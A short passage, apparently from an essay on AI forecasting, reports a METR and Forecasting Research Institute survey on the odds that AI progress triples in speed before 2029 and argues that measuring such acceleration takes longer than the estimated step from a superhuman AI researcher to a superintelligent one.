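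Forecasters disagree about how closely ability and acceleration are linked. In a pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 AI experts gave a median 20% chance that progress would triple in speed before 2029, and 10 people with excellent forecasting records gave 8%. The survey measured progress by growth in effective compute and relied on an imaginary expert panel to judge when two very different AIs perform equally well. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the two groups put the chance at 20.5% and 18%. Assuming that AI beat people at day-long research tasks hardly changed either group's forecast, because many already expected it. Most respondents therefore thought AI could outperform researchers on month-long projects without tripling the speed of progress before 2029.

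Measuring acceleration also takes time. Analysts need results from several models before and after a change in pace to distinguish it from noise, and METR's factor of two relies on a year of results after the change. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate for the step from a SAR to a SIAR is about three and a half months. On that estimate, if METR began another eleven-week investigation on the day a company reached a SAR, it would have about four weeks left to write its report before the SIAR arrived.
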